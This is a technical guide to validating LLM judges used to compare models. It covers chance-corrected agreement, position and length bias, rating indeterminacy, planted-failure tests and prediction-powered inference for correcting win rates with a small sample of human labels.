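By chance, the judge and the human would both accept $0.85\times0.85$, or 72.25%, of the answers and both reject $0.15\times0.15$, or 2.25%. So $p_e$ is 0.745, and kappa is $(0.85-0.745)/(1-0.745)$, or 0.41. The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the judge, which caught only half of the 30 answers that the human rejected. A judge that accepted everything would also agree with the human 85% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. If both raters accepted half the answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

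On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 84.9% agreement. Chance agreement probably explains only about half of the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Their agreement rate leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If the three labels are about equally common, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is one third, and a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on 67% of all comparisons. Including ties would then lower agreement from 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance would reduce that to a kappa of 0.51. GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench in 2023 fell by a similar amount when ties were included. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points.

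An agreement rate therefore means little unless the team also states how it treated ties and how common each label was.

Kappa can understate agreement when one label is very common. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for deliberately skewed validation sets, because it can fall sharply there even when raters nearly always agree. The paper reports two alternatives. PABAK, or prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement for two labels at one half, which gives $2p_o-1$. Gwet's AC1 sets it at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of answers the two raters accept. For the 200 answers above, kappa is 0.41, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.80. The simplest solution is to publish the table of counts so readers can compute whichever they prefer. For a win rate near 50%, all three are almost equal.

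### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

A judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. The table gives kappa for six of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
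| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18) | 0.29 (19) | 0.62 (21) |

Norman and colleagues give the largest shift as 14 places in their abstract, but their full table shows Llama 3.3 70B falling 15, from 5th to 20th. Part of the movement in rank is noise. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench span only 0.135, so neighbors in the ranking differ by about 0.007 on average, which is less than the standard error of each kappa (roughly 0.015). But Llama's fall is too large to be noise. The model agreed with 84% of the human preferences on MT-Bench and only 66% of the labels on JudgeBench, where guessing would give about 50%.

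A judge can thus be good at predicting which answer people will like but bad at identifying the correct one, and a high score on MT-Bench wouldn't reveal this weakness. The example team's prompts include factual questions, so the team should check the judge on some pairs in which one answer contains a known error.

### Repeatable but biased judges

Norman and colleagues also measured whether a judge gives the same verdict when asked again. They reported this test–retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two sets of labels. They then swapped the order of the two answers to measure position bias, which they defined as the distance between 0.5 and the share of calls in which the answer shown first wins. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped.

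| Judge | Test–retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit and also the most position-biased. A judge can be both, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. A team also can't infer a judge's bias from its provider. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias, 0.002, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same provider, had the second highest.

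MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen did when the order changed, but it showed little position bias, presumably because its changes went about equally in both directions. The team needs both the flip rate and the position bias, since a judge with low position bias can still give many unstable verdicts. Harder questions also made most judges less stable. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

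Norman and colleagues turn these results into a minimum validation protocol:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to any raw agreement rate, and treat the corrected figure as the main one.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the judging at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the service generates each verdict afresh.
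4. Use at least two benchmarks, one labeled by preference and one by correctness.
5. If test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol is cheap, but it isn't sufficient for a fine-tuning project. A judge with a bias just under 0.10 would pass, even though the first answer could win almost 60% of the time. Some hosted models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer accept a temperature setting, so users can't follow step 3 exactly with them. Most importantly, a judge can pass every step on public benchmarks without anyone testing it on the kind of answers it will compare.

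### Four cheap tests on the team's own answers

The example team has already judged all 300 pairs in both orders and counted 48 as ties because the verdict changed. It can now check which position those verdicts favored. Suppose the answer shown first won both calls on 40 of these pairs, and the answer shown second won both on the other 8. The first position then won $0.5+(40-8)/(2\times300)$, or 55.3% of all calls, and a 40-to-8 split would almost never arise by chance. Judging both orders stops this bias from favoring either model. But every pair that flips becomes a tie, even when one answer was clearly better, so a strongly biased judge pulls the win rate towards 50% and can hide a real gain.

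To test for length bias, the team can have a language model lengthen 50 answers by restating what they already say. Someone should check that the additions contain nothing new. The judge then compares each padded answer with its original, in both orders. A good judge should prefer the original or be undecided, so a judge that usually picks the padded version is rewarding length. This test gives little indication of how much the bias affects real comparisons, where the answers also differ in quality. To estimate that, the team can pad the losing answer in 50 real pairs and judge them again. If 7 verdicts now favor the padded answer, but only 2 change in that direction when the team repeats the original calls without padding, then padding changed about 5 of the 50 verdicts.

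Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They suggest ordinary pairwise evaluations no longer need to focus on length bias. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval had depended heavily on whether its instructions asked for concise or detailed answers.

Newer judges may well be less easily swayed, but the two studies also measured different things. The AlpacaEval test changed the answers to see how the scores moved, while the audit looked for a pattern in existing answers. Some of those were long because they were thorough, others because they rambled. A judge could reward padding in some pairs, penalize rambling in others, and still show a correlation near zero. The audit's correlations are also lower than one would expect, since with 2,391 pairs chance alone typically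 produces a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and warn against generalizing beyond it, so the padding test is still worth its small cost.

The RAND Corporation has released a free tool that automates such tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model rewrites answers in several ways, a person can accept, edit or reject each rewrite, and the tool then measures how often the judge gives the expected score. Dev and colleagues tried it on four judges with about ten items per test. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge decides whether an answer is harmful, and in PERSUADE it scores a school essay from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged across all four.

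| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicate) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Longer, same content | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter, same content | 73% | not reported | 48% |
| Different spacing or indentation (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Rewritten so that the correct verdict reverses | 50% | 63% | not used |

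Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes cause larger drops than changes in wording. This is doubtful for the essays, because the judges gave the expected score for only 38% of the unchanged duplicates. Each figure is also based on only about 40 judgments, so the margin of error is around 15 points. The best evidence of length bias is the fall from 83% to 65% on FORTRESS, and even that could be chance. On HarmBench, the longer versions did better than the duplicates. A team that runs such tests should include unchanged duplicates, because otherwise it will mistake the judge's ordinary errors for an effect of length or format.

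For the formatting test, the example team can strip the Markdown from both answers in all 300 pairs and judge them again, which costs a few dollars. If the win rate falls from 58% to 52%, most of the measured gain depended on formatting. Users may find a list easier to read, in which case the judge's preference for formatting is not a bias. The human labelers should therefore see the answers as users will, with bold type and bullet points instead of asterisks.

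The team should also check how often its software fails to find a verdict in the judge's reply. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audits both this failure rate and how the software handles the failures. If the software silently records each failure as a tie, the win rate is pulled towards 50%.

The remaining test compares the judge with people on the same items. Two team members independently label the same 60 pairs. If they agree on 70% of the pairs and the judge's labels match each person's about as often, the judge is doing roughly as well as a third colleague would. If they agree on 90% but the judge's labels match theirs on only 70%, the judge or its instructions are more likely to be at fault. With 60 pairs, this test can detect only a large shortfall.

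### When people legitimately disagree

Raters can disagree without either being wrong. One answer about the Great Depression may be short and clear and another fuller but denser, and a sensible rater could accept either as the better one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) studies this problem. Most validation studies use forced choice, in which the rater has to pick one label. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply.

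Forcing people to choose one label hides whether they would also have accepted the other. Suppose 100 people must label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and 60 choose "toxic". Each person may have considered only one label acceptable. Or 40 may have accepted only "toxic", 20 only "not toxic", and 40 both, with this last group splitting evenly when forced to choose. The recorded choices are the same, but 60% of people would accept "toxic" in the first case and 80% in the second. A moderator who removes comments that at least 70% of people would accept as toxic would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets, meaning the labels each person accepts, can be recovered only if the instructions provide an option for every possible set, such as "both labels are reasonable".

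When more than one label is acceptable, language models and people often choose differently. A judge that leans towards "toxic" when it is undecided will disagree with people who lean the other way, even if both would accept the same labels. A team that selects its judge by forced-choice agreement can therefore reject the better one. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges picked by the usual validation performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets. That figure rests partly on simulation, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices and the researchers had to vary an assumption about how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other.

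They recommend writing instructions that cover the undecided cases, or collecting response sets where that isn't possible. If forced choices already exist, about 100 items labeled both ways recovered most of the benefit in their experiments. With several forced choices per item and nothing else, one can compare the whole distribution of human labels with the distribution of the judge's repeated verdicts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

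$$\sum_k h_k\log\frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$, and $j_k$ is the share of the judge's calls that returned it. If people split 60–40, a judge that splits 55–45 has a divergence of 0.005, and one that splits 90–10 has a divergence of 0.31. Both judges agree with the majority, so an ordinary agreement rate would be the same for both.

The example team can't afford several labels per pair, but it can add one question to its form: "Would it also be reasonable to prefer the other answer?" If the labeler says no and the judge picks the other answer, the judge is probably wrong. The remaining pairs can reveal a preference that the humans don't share. If the judge picks the fine-tuned model's answer on 16 of 20 such pairs, the result is unlikely to be chance, and the team should find out what those 16 answers have in common.

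### The alternative annotator test

The comparison between two colleagues and the judge doesn't establish how close is close enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 examples.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person and the judge with the remaining labelers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label the pairs, and the test leaves out Ana. On a pair where Ben and Carla both prefer the new answer, the judge does better than Ana if it agrees with them and she doesn't. If the judge and Ana both agree with them, the judge and Ana tie. The test repeats this for every pair and every person, then checks whether the judge matches the remaining labelers at least as well as the person it would replace, with an allowance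 for its lower cost.

Calderon and colleagues also define the average advantage probability, the chance that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. Since ties count in the model's favor, this number will be high whenever the examples are easy, so the team should include difficult pairs in the same proportion as in its real data.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed, out of six models and four methods tested. This is encouraging, but picking the best of many combinations on the same labels makes a lucky pass more likely, as with the ten checkpoints in the previous section. The example team should therefore choose its judge and instructions before running the test.

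Three people labeling 60 pairs each would take nine hours in total, three times as long as a single set. The paper also offers a version for teams with only one qualified labeler, which compares the judge with that single expert. In either version, careless labelers make the test easy to pass. A judge that passes can still favor one of the two models, so the next section corrects the win rate itself.

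### Planted failures and base rates

A win rate is a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose preference training has made the team's model invent sources in 1% of its answers. The 300 held-out answers would contain about three cases, and the 60 that people read would probably contain none. The team would have to rely on the judge to find them, and even a good judge may produce mostly false alarms.

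If failures occur at a base rate $b$, and the judge flags a share $d$ of the real failures and a share $f$ of the sound answers, the precision of its flags, meaning the share that are correct, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

With a judge that catches every failure, the results are:

| Base rate of failures | Precision with 1% false alarms | Precision with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
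| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

If 0.1% of answers are failures, a set of 100,000 contains 100 failures. A judge that catches all 100 but has a 1% false-alarm rate will also flag 999 sound answers.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use. The company checks the products' answers with language-model judges, each instructed to detect one kind of failure, such as harmful content, excessive praise or text that breaks off. Over six months, these judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined the reported failures and did not confirm 94% of them. A provider's upgrade to a judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products hadn't become less accurate.

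The company changed 21 of its judges in three ways. It chose a model for each task separately, rewrote the instructions to reserve a "fail" for clear and serious cases, and ran most judges several times on the same answer, raising an alarm only if every run failed it. If a single run flags a borderline answer 30% of the time, three independent runs all flag it only 2.7% of the time. If a single run catches an obvious failure 99% of the time, all three still catch it 97% of the time. Repeated runs don't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time. To reduce the cost, the program stops as soon as one run passes the answer.

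Rohlfs and colleagues tested the old and new judges on 2,482 synthetic cases. The old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6% precision). The new judges raised 88, of which 43 were correct (49% precision). At least 30 of those 43 were malformed or cut-off answers, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the judges catch subtler failures.

A judge that flags nothing raises no false alarms, so the company also tested whether its new judges caught real problems. It built 570 cases of severe failure, each an unmistakable example of what one judge should detect, and people reviewed every case. The new judges caught all of them, while individual judges had caught between 73% and 100% before the changes. But a judge with a perfect score on a small set could still miss some failures. If a judge catches all $n$ planted cases, the lower end of the 95% interval for its detection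 rate is $0.025^{1/n}$. That is 73.5% for 12 cases, the company's smallest set, and 95.4% for 79, its largest.

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. Rohlfs and colleagues adjusted the judges on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure precision, with no held-out set. They also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. The planted failures were deliberately blatant, so they don't show how many moderate failures the new judges miss.

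Dev and colleagues tried subtler cases, using RAND's tool to insert violations into 16 records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Three of the four judges each caught 14, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. People had to correct 14 of the 16 generated records before they were usable, so a team shouldn't expect a language model to write good planted cases unaided.

The example team could take 50 of its model's real answers, insert an invented source into each, and mix them with the 300 held-out answers before judging. Some of the invented sources should be obvious and others plausible, and the team should report the detection rate for each kind separately. Someone then checks by hand every real answer the judge flags, which takes little time if there are few false alarms. If the judge catches all 50 planted cases and flags none of the 300 real answers, the model probably invents sources in fewer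 than about 1% of its answers. This estimate covers only invented sources that are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

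## Correcting a biased judge with a few human labels: an essay-scoring study

A judge can agree well with people and still produce a false finding when a team compares averages of its scores. Arawjo (2026) demonstrates this on real essays in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The remedy is to have people score a small random sample of the same items and to use the differences between their scores and the judge's as a correction. Arawjo's free Python package, evalstats, does the calculations.

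### A difference that wasn't in the human scores

The data are 860 essays by US students learning English, on four topics: being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology, and positive attitudes. Two trained raters scored every essay from 1 to 5, so Arawjo knew what a correct analysis should find. Arawjo picked these topics because their human scores were so similar. The averages ran only from 3.06 to 3.15, and the scores for all 860 essays gave a p-value of 0.47, which is no evidence that any topic produced better writing.

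The paper then follows an imaginary researcher who can't afford human scores for every essay. The researcher uses six inexpensive models from six providers, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score all the essays, and averages the six scores. The researcher then checks these averages against human scores for 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. The weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.66. That counts as "substantial agreement" under a widely used rule of thumb.

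Reassured, the researcher analyzes the judges' scores for all 860 essays as if people had given them. The procedure looks careful, but it leads to a false finding that the topics differ. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups by rank, gives a p-value of 0.00019. Three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly, even after Holm's correction. For instance, essays on distance learning average 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003).

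When Arawjo corrects the same analysis with the 120 human scores, the p-value rises to 0.31 and no two topics differ significantly. This result held up over 300 random draws of 30 essays per topic. The median kappa was 0.63, and the corrected test gave a significant result in 15 draws, the 5% expected by chance. The uncorrected test gives the same false result every time because it doesn't use the human scores.

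Testing only the 120 human scores would have avoided false differences just as well here as correcting the judges' scores. With either method, a researcher who required both the overall test and a pairwise test to be significant would have reported a false difference in 3.7% of the draws. But keeping the judges' scores improved precision, making the corrected analysis about as precise as one with 47 human-scored essays per topic. The study used one dataset, chosen because its topics don't differ, so it can't show how often uncorrected judges mislead researchers in general.

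### Why high agreement didn't protect the researcher

The averaged judges overrated the essays on being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those on distance learning by 0.06. Errors this small hardly affect kappa, which mostly reflects how well the judges separate strong essays from weak ones, but they affect a comparison of topic averages far more. Suppose scores within a topic have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The difference between two averages of 200 essays each then has a standard error of 0.06, so the false gap of 0.21 points between these two topics is 3.5 standard errors. Scoring more essays would make a false finding more likely, because it would shrink the standard error without reducing the bias.

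A judge with higher agreement can even be riskier. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, false findings were most frequent when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, and they fell to the expected 5% only above 0.99. Reducing a judge's random error raises its kappa but also makes any remaining bias stand out. With yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, though a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still have a false-positive rate of about 37%. The risk comes from biases that differ between the groups being compared, because a bias that raised every group's score equally would cancel out.

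A judge's agreement rate with people puts only a loose limit on the error in a win rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that agrees with people a share $r$ of the time can misestimate the win rate by up to $1-r$ in either direction. With 85% agreement on 300 pairs, for example, all 45 disagreements could favor the new model, which would make its measured win rate 15 points too high.

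A bias can also hide a real improvement, as Arawjo illustrates with synthetic data. A student is building an app for practicing job interviews and adds style rules that make its written feedback shorter and plainer. A judge scores both versions' feedback on 60 practice sessions, out of 25 points. In the simulation, the plainer version is truly 1.5 points better, but the judge has a bias toward longer feedback that nearly cancels this advantage. The judge rates the plainer version 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the student is ready to drop the rules. The student then scores the feedback from 15 of the sessions by hand, and the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

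The judge's agreement with the student was again high (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), so it didn't reveal the bias. The correction works without anyone knowing why the judge errs, so the student didn't have to suspect a length bias. But 15 labels are not always enough. Over 60 random repetitions, the corrected estimate averaged 1.46 points, very close to the true value, but the correction reversed the verdict in only about 63% of them.

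### Prediction-powered inference

Arawjo's correction is a form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let $H$ be the human score for an item and $J$ the judge's score for the same item. Since $H=J+(H-J)$ for every item, the same holds for the averages:

$$\mathbb E[H]=\mathbb E[J]+\mathbb E[H-J]$$

The team can estimate $\mathbb E[J]$ from all $N$ items that the judge scored, which is cheap. It can estimate $\mathbb E[H-J]$ from the $n$ items in the calibration set $C$, which have both scores. Adding the two gives

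$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in C}(H_i-J_i)$$

If the judge is 5 points too generous on average, the second term will be about −5 points, whatever the cause of the generosity. The estimate is unbiased as long as the calibration set is a random sample of the $N$ items. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{N}+\Big(\frac1n-\frac1N\Big)\mathrm{Var}(H-J)$$

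The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if people scored all $N$ items. The second part is the uncertainty added by having people score only $n$ of them. It is small when the judge's errors are similar, so a judge that is wrong by the same amount on every item is as useful as a perfect one. If a team subtracted the estimated bias from the judge's scores and ran an ordinary test on them, it would leave out the second part, and its interval would be much too narrow.

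If the judge's errors vary a lot, $\mathrm{Var}(H-J)$ can exceed $\mathrm{Var}(H)$, and using the judge then makes the estimate worse than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight $w$ on the judge's scores:

$$\hat\theta_w=\bar H_n+w\,(\bar J_N-\bar J_n)$$

Here $\bar H_n$ and $\bar J_n$ are the average human and judge scores on the calibration set, and $\bar J_N$ is the judge's average over all the items. A weight of 0 gives the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the estimate above. If the judge's average is higher on all the items than on the calibration set, the calibration set probably contains slightly worse answers than usual, and the formula raises the human average to allow for that. The variance is smallest when

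$$w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H,J)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)}$$

which is the slope of the line that best predicts the human scores from the judge's. (Published versions often average the judge's scores over the unlabeled items only. This changes the value of the best weight but not the variance it achieves.)

For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best weight gives the smallest possible variance in large samples. Even the unweighted version has a smaller variance than the correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the next section explains.

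### A win rate corrected by hand

The example team's judge gave the fine-tuned model a win rate of 58% on 300 pairs. Suppose the team labels 60 of those pairs at random, always choosing a winner, with these results:

| | Judge picks new model | Judge ties | Judge picks baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prefers new model | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Human prefers baseline | 8 | 5 | 16 |

On these 60 pairs, the judge gave the new model 30 wins and 10 ties, a win rate of 58.3% with ties counted as half a win. The human labels favored the new model on 31 pairs, or 51.7%. The judge therefore overstated the win rate by 6.7 percentage points, so the unweighted estimate is $58-6.7$, or 51.3%.

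The weighted version uses a weight of 0.53, which is the covariance between the human and judge points (0.109) divided by the variance of the judge's points (0.205). The estimate is $51.7+0.53\times(58-58.3)$, or 51.5%. Its standard error is 5.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the unweighted version and 6.5 for the human labels alone. The 95% interval runs from about 40% to 63%.

The team therefore can't claim that people prefer its new model. It also hasn't shown that they don't, because the corrected interval still includes 58%. The uncorrected interval of 53% to 63% was narrower only because it didn't account for the chance that the judge might favor one side. With a judge this accurate, the team would need about 130 labels for the interval around a corrected win rate of 58% to exclude 50%. Labeling that many pairs would take six and a half hours at three minutes each.

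Arawjo lists win rates as a possible addition to evalstats, so for now the team may have to do this calculation itself. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to human win rates, counting ties as half-wins, as here. It finds that a judge's scores can be on the wrong scale, and that rescaling them to match the human labels provides much of the available gain in precision. This matters most for judges that return a probability or a grade instead of a choice.

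### How many labels the judge is worth

With the best weight, the corrected estimate is as precise as a larger sample of human labels with no judge. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge scores, the size of that larger sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac nN\right)}$$

With 30 labels, 300 judged items and a squared correlation of 0.4, the effective number of labels is $30/(1-0.4\times0.9)$, or 47, so the judge has added the equivalent of 17 labels. In the win-rate example, the squared correlation is 0.23, and the 60 labels are equivalent to 73.

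| Squared correlation | 30 labels, 300 judged items | 30 labels, unlimited judged items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 107 | 150 |

Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Judges that compare similar models will often fall below 0.4. When the win rate is near 50%, there are no ties and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the correlation is $2a-1$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. A squared correlation of 0.4 then requires 82% agreement. GPT-4's 70% agreement rate on similar models in MT-Bench gives only 0.16. Two human labelers agreed 81% of the time on that benchmark, so even a second person acting as the judge would have fallen just short of 0.4.

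Arawjo's collection of real judge data supports this. For app store reviews, the judges' scores correlated at 0.82 with the human ones. For votes from Chatbot Arena, the correlation was 0.24, or 0.06 when squared. At that level, the example team's 60 labels would be as informative as 63 labels without the judge, so the team should spend its time collecting more labels rather than judging more prompts.

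When a judge scores two models' answers separately on the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the human's score difference and the judge's score difference on each prompt. The judge's raw scores can correlate well with human scores because both are higher on prompts that produce good answers, even if the judge's scores don't distinguish the two models.

### Collecting the human labels

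Adapted to the example team's project, Arawjo's procedure is:

1. Choose the judge and write its instructions using other pairs. Even reading a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt fits the judge to those pairs, so its errors there will look smaller than they are elsewhere.
2. Draw the pairs for labeling at random from the full set of 300. If people score the two models' answers separately, they must score both answers to each chosen prompt.
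3. Hide which model wrote each answer and what the judge decided, and shuffle the order of the answers.
4. Label at least 30 items per condition, meaning for each group or model that gets its own average. The software reports no corrected statistics below 15.
5. Compute the squared correlation. If it is below 0.2, use the human labels alone.
6. Otherwise apply the correction, however high the agreement is.
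7. Report how the team drew the sample, who labeled it, the squared correlation, the effective sample size and the corrected interval.

Random sampling matters because the correction assumes that the judge errs on the other 240 pairs as it does on the labeled 60. If a team labels only the pairs that look interesting, or the ones where the judge's verdict changed with the order, the measured error will describe only pairs of that kind. In Arawjo's simulations, non-random labeling raised the worst false-positive rate of one corrected test from 12% to 59%. Skipping difficult pairs also makes the sample non-random, so labelers should give their best guess on every pair they draw.

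Blinding is rarely perfect. An essay about distance learning reveals its topic, and a fine-tuned model may have a style that its developers recognize, so someone outside the project should ideally label at least some of the pairs. The correction assumes the human labels are correct, so any preference the labelers all share carries over into the corrected win rate, while careless labels pull it towards 50%.

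If the judge matches all 30 human labels, the formula gives an error estimate of zero with no uncertainty, even though 30 matches are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 12%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, with the judge wrong once in each direction, and disclosing them in the report.

### Intervals from small samples

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate relies on an approximation that can fail with a few dozen items. Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the items, as suggested earlier for the length-controlled win rate. Arawjo tested both kinds of interval and many others on samples of 15 to 100. The table shows how often a 95% interval for a pass rate contained the true value.

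| Items | Bootstrap, synthetic data | Wilson, synthetic data | Bootstrap, real benchmarks | Wilson, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 86% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The Wilson interval for a share $p$ of $n$ items, with $z=1.96$, is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a model passes 15 tests out of 15, every bootstrap redraw also contains 15 passes, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%. This problem is most common when pass rates are close to 0 or 100%, as many were in the synthetic data, so the bootstrap should fail less badly for a win rate near 50%. Arawjo still advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For graded scores with fixed limits, the paper recommends a t interval computed on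 a logit scale, which keeps the result within the limits. For the difference between two models' pass rates on the same items, it recommends an interval by Bonett and Price.

Arawjo compared eight prompts for a small model by repeatedly drawing 20 support tickets from a set of 120 with known results. The prompt with the highest score was not the best choice in 43% of the draws. Ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true difference between two prompts only 88% of the time. The intervals in evalstats were reliable but wide, and they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

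*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which introduces GLIDE, another library for correcting judges, still presents a bootstrap method as the option for small samples. Arawjo's coverage figures come from ordinary scores, with no judge to correct, so they don't show that GLIDE's method fails. Until someone tests that method against a t interval, the t interval is the more cautious choice with 60 labels.

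Small samples also make the weight unreliable. In theory, the weighted version is never less precise than the human labels alone when the sample is large, but with 15 to 50 labels, a badly estimated weight can make the result worse. The software therefore recomputes the weight on 800 random redraws of the labels and calculates how often it is at least 0.5. It then averages the original weight with that share, counting the original for half of the average when there are 20 labels and three-quarters when there are 60. The software also widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in the weight. With a very good judge, these adjustments slightly reduce statistical power.

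### The factor-of-two limit

A better statistical correction can't make a weak judge save much more labeling. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no scores and prove that no unbiased correction can multiply the effective number of labels by more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$, however many items the judge scores. They also show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, the correction can at most double the effective number of labels, so the team still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge.

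For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge misgrades 10 of the 100 answers. In a favorable case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. If the judge instead accepts five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.20 and each label counts as 1.25. A judge that accepts every answer also has 90% agreement, but it saves no labels.

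The proof assumes that the team labels a random sample and that the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. That upper limit is a fair comparison of ability only if judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. When judging is much easier, a judge can save more labels. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar bound for judges that return a probability, but only for prediction-powered inference.

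These conditions don't cover a small model with a much stronger judge. If the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, with $\varepsilon$ below 1, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. For example, if the model gets 40% of its answers wrong and the judge misjudges 10% of all the answers, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and the limit is 8. The actual gain would be much lower. If the judge's mistakes split evenly between the two kinds, $\rho^2$ is 0.63 and each label counts for 2.7.

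The gains in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were also modest. On MMLU, with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest judge they tried evaluated Llama 2 7B. A team that fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model for tasks with right and wrong answers might hope to save somewhat more than half its labels, but should still plan to label a substantial sample.

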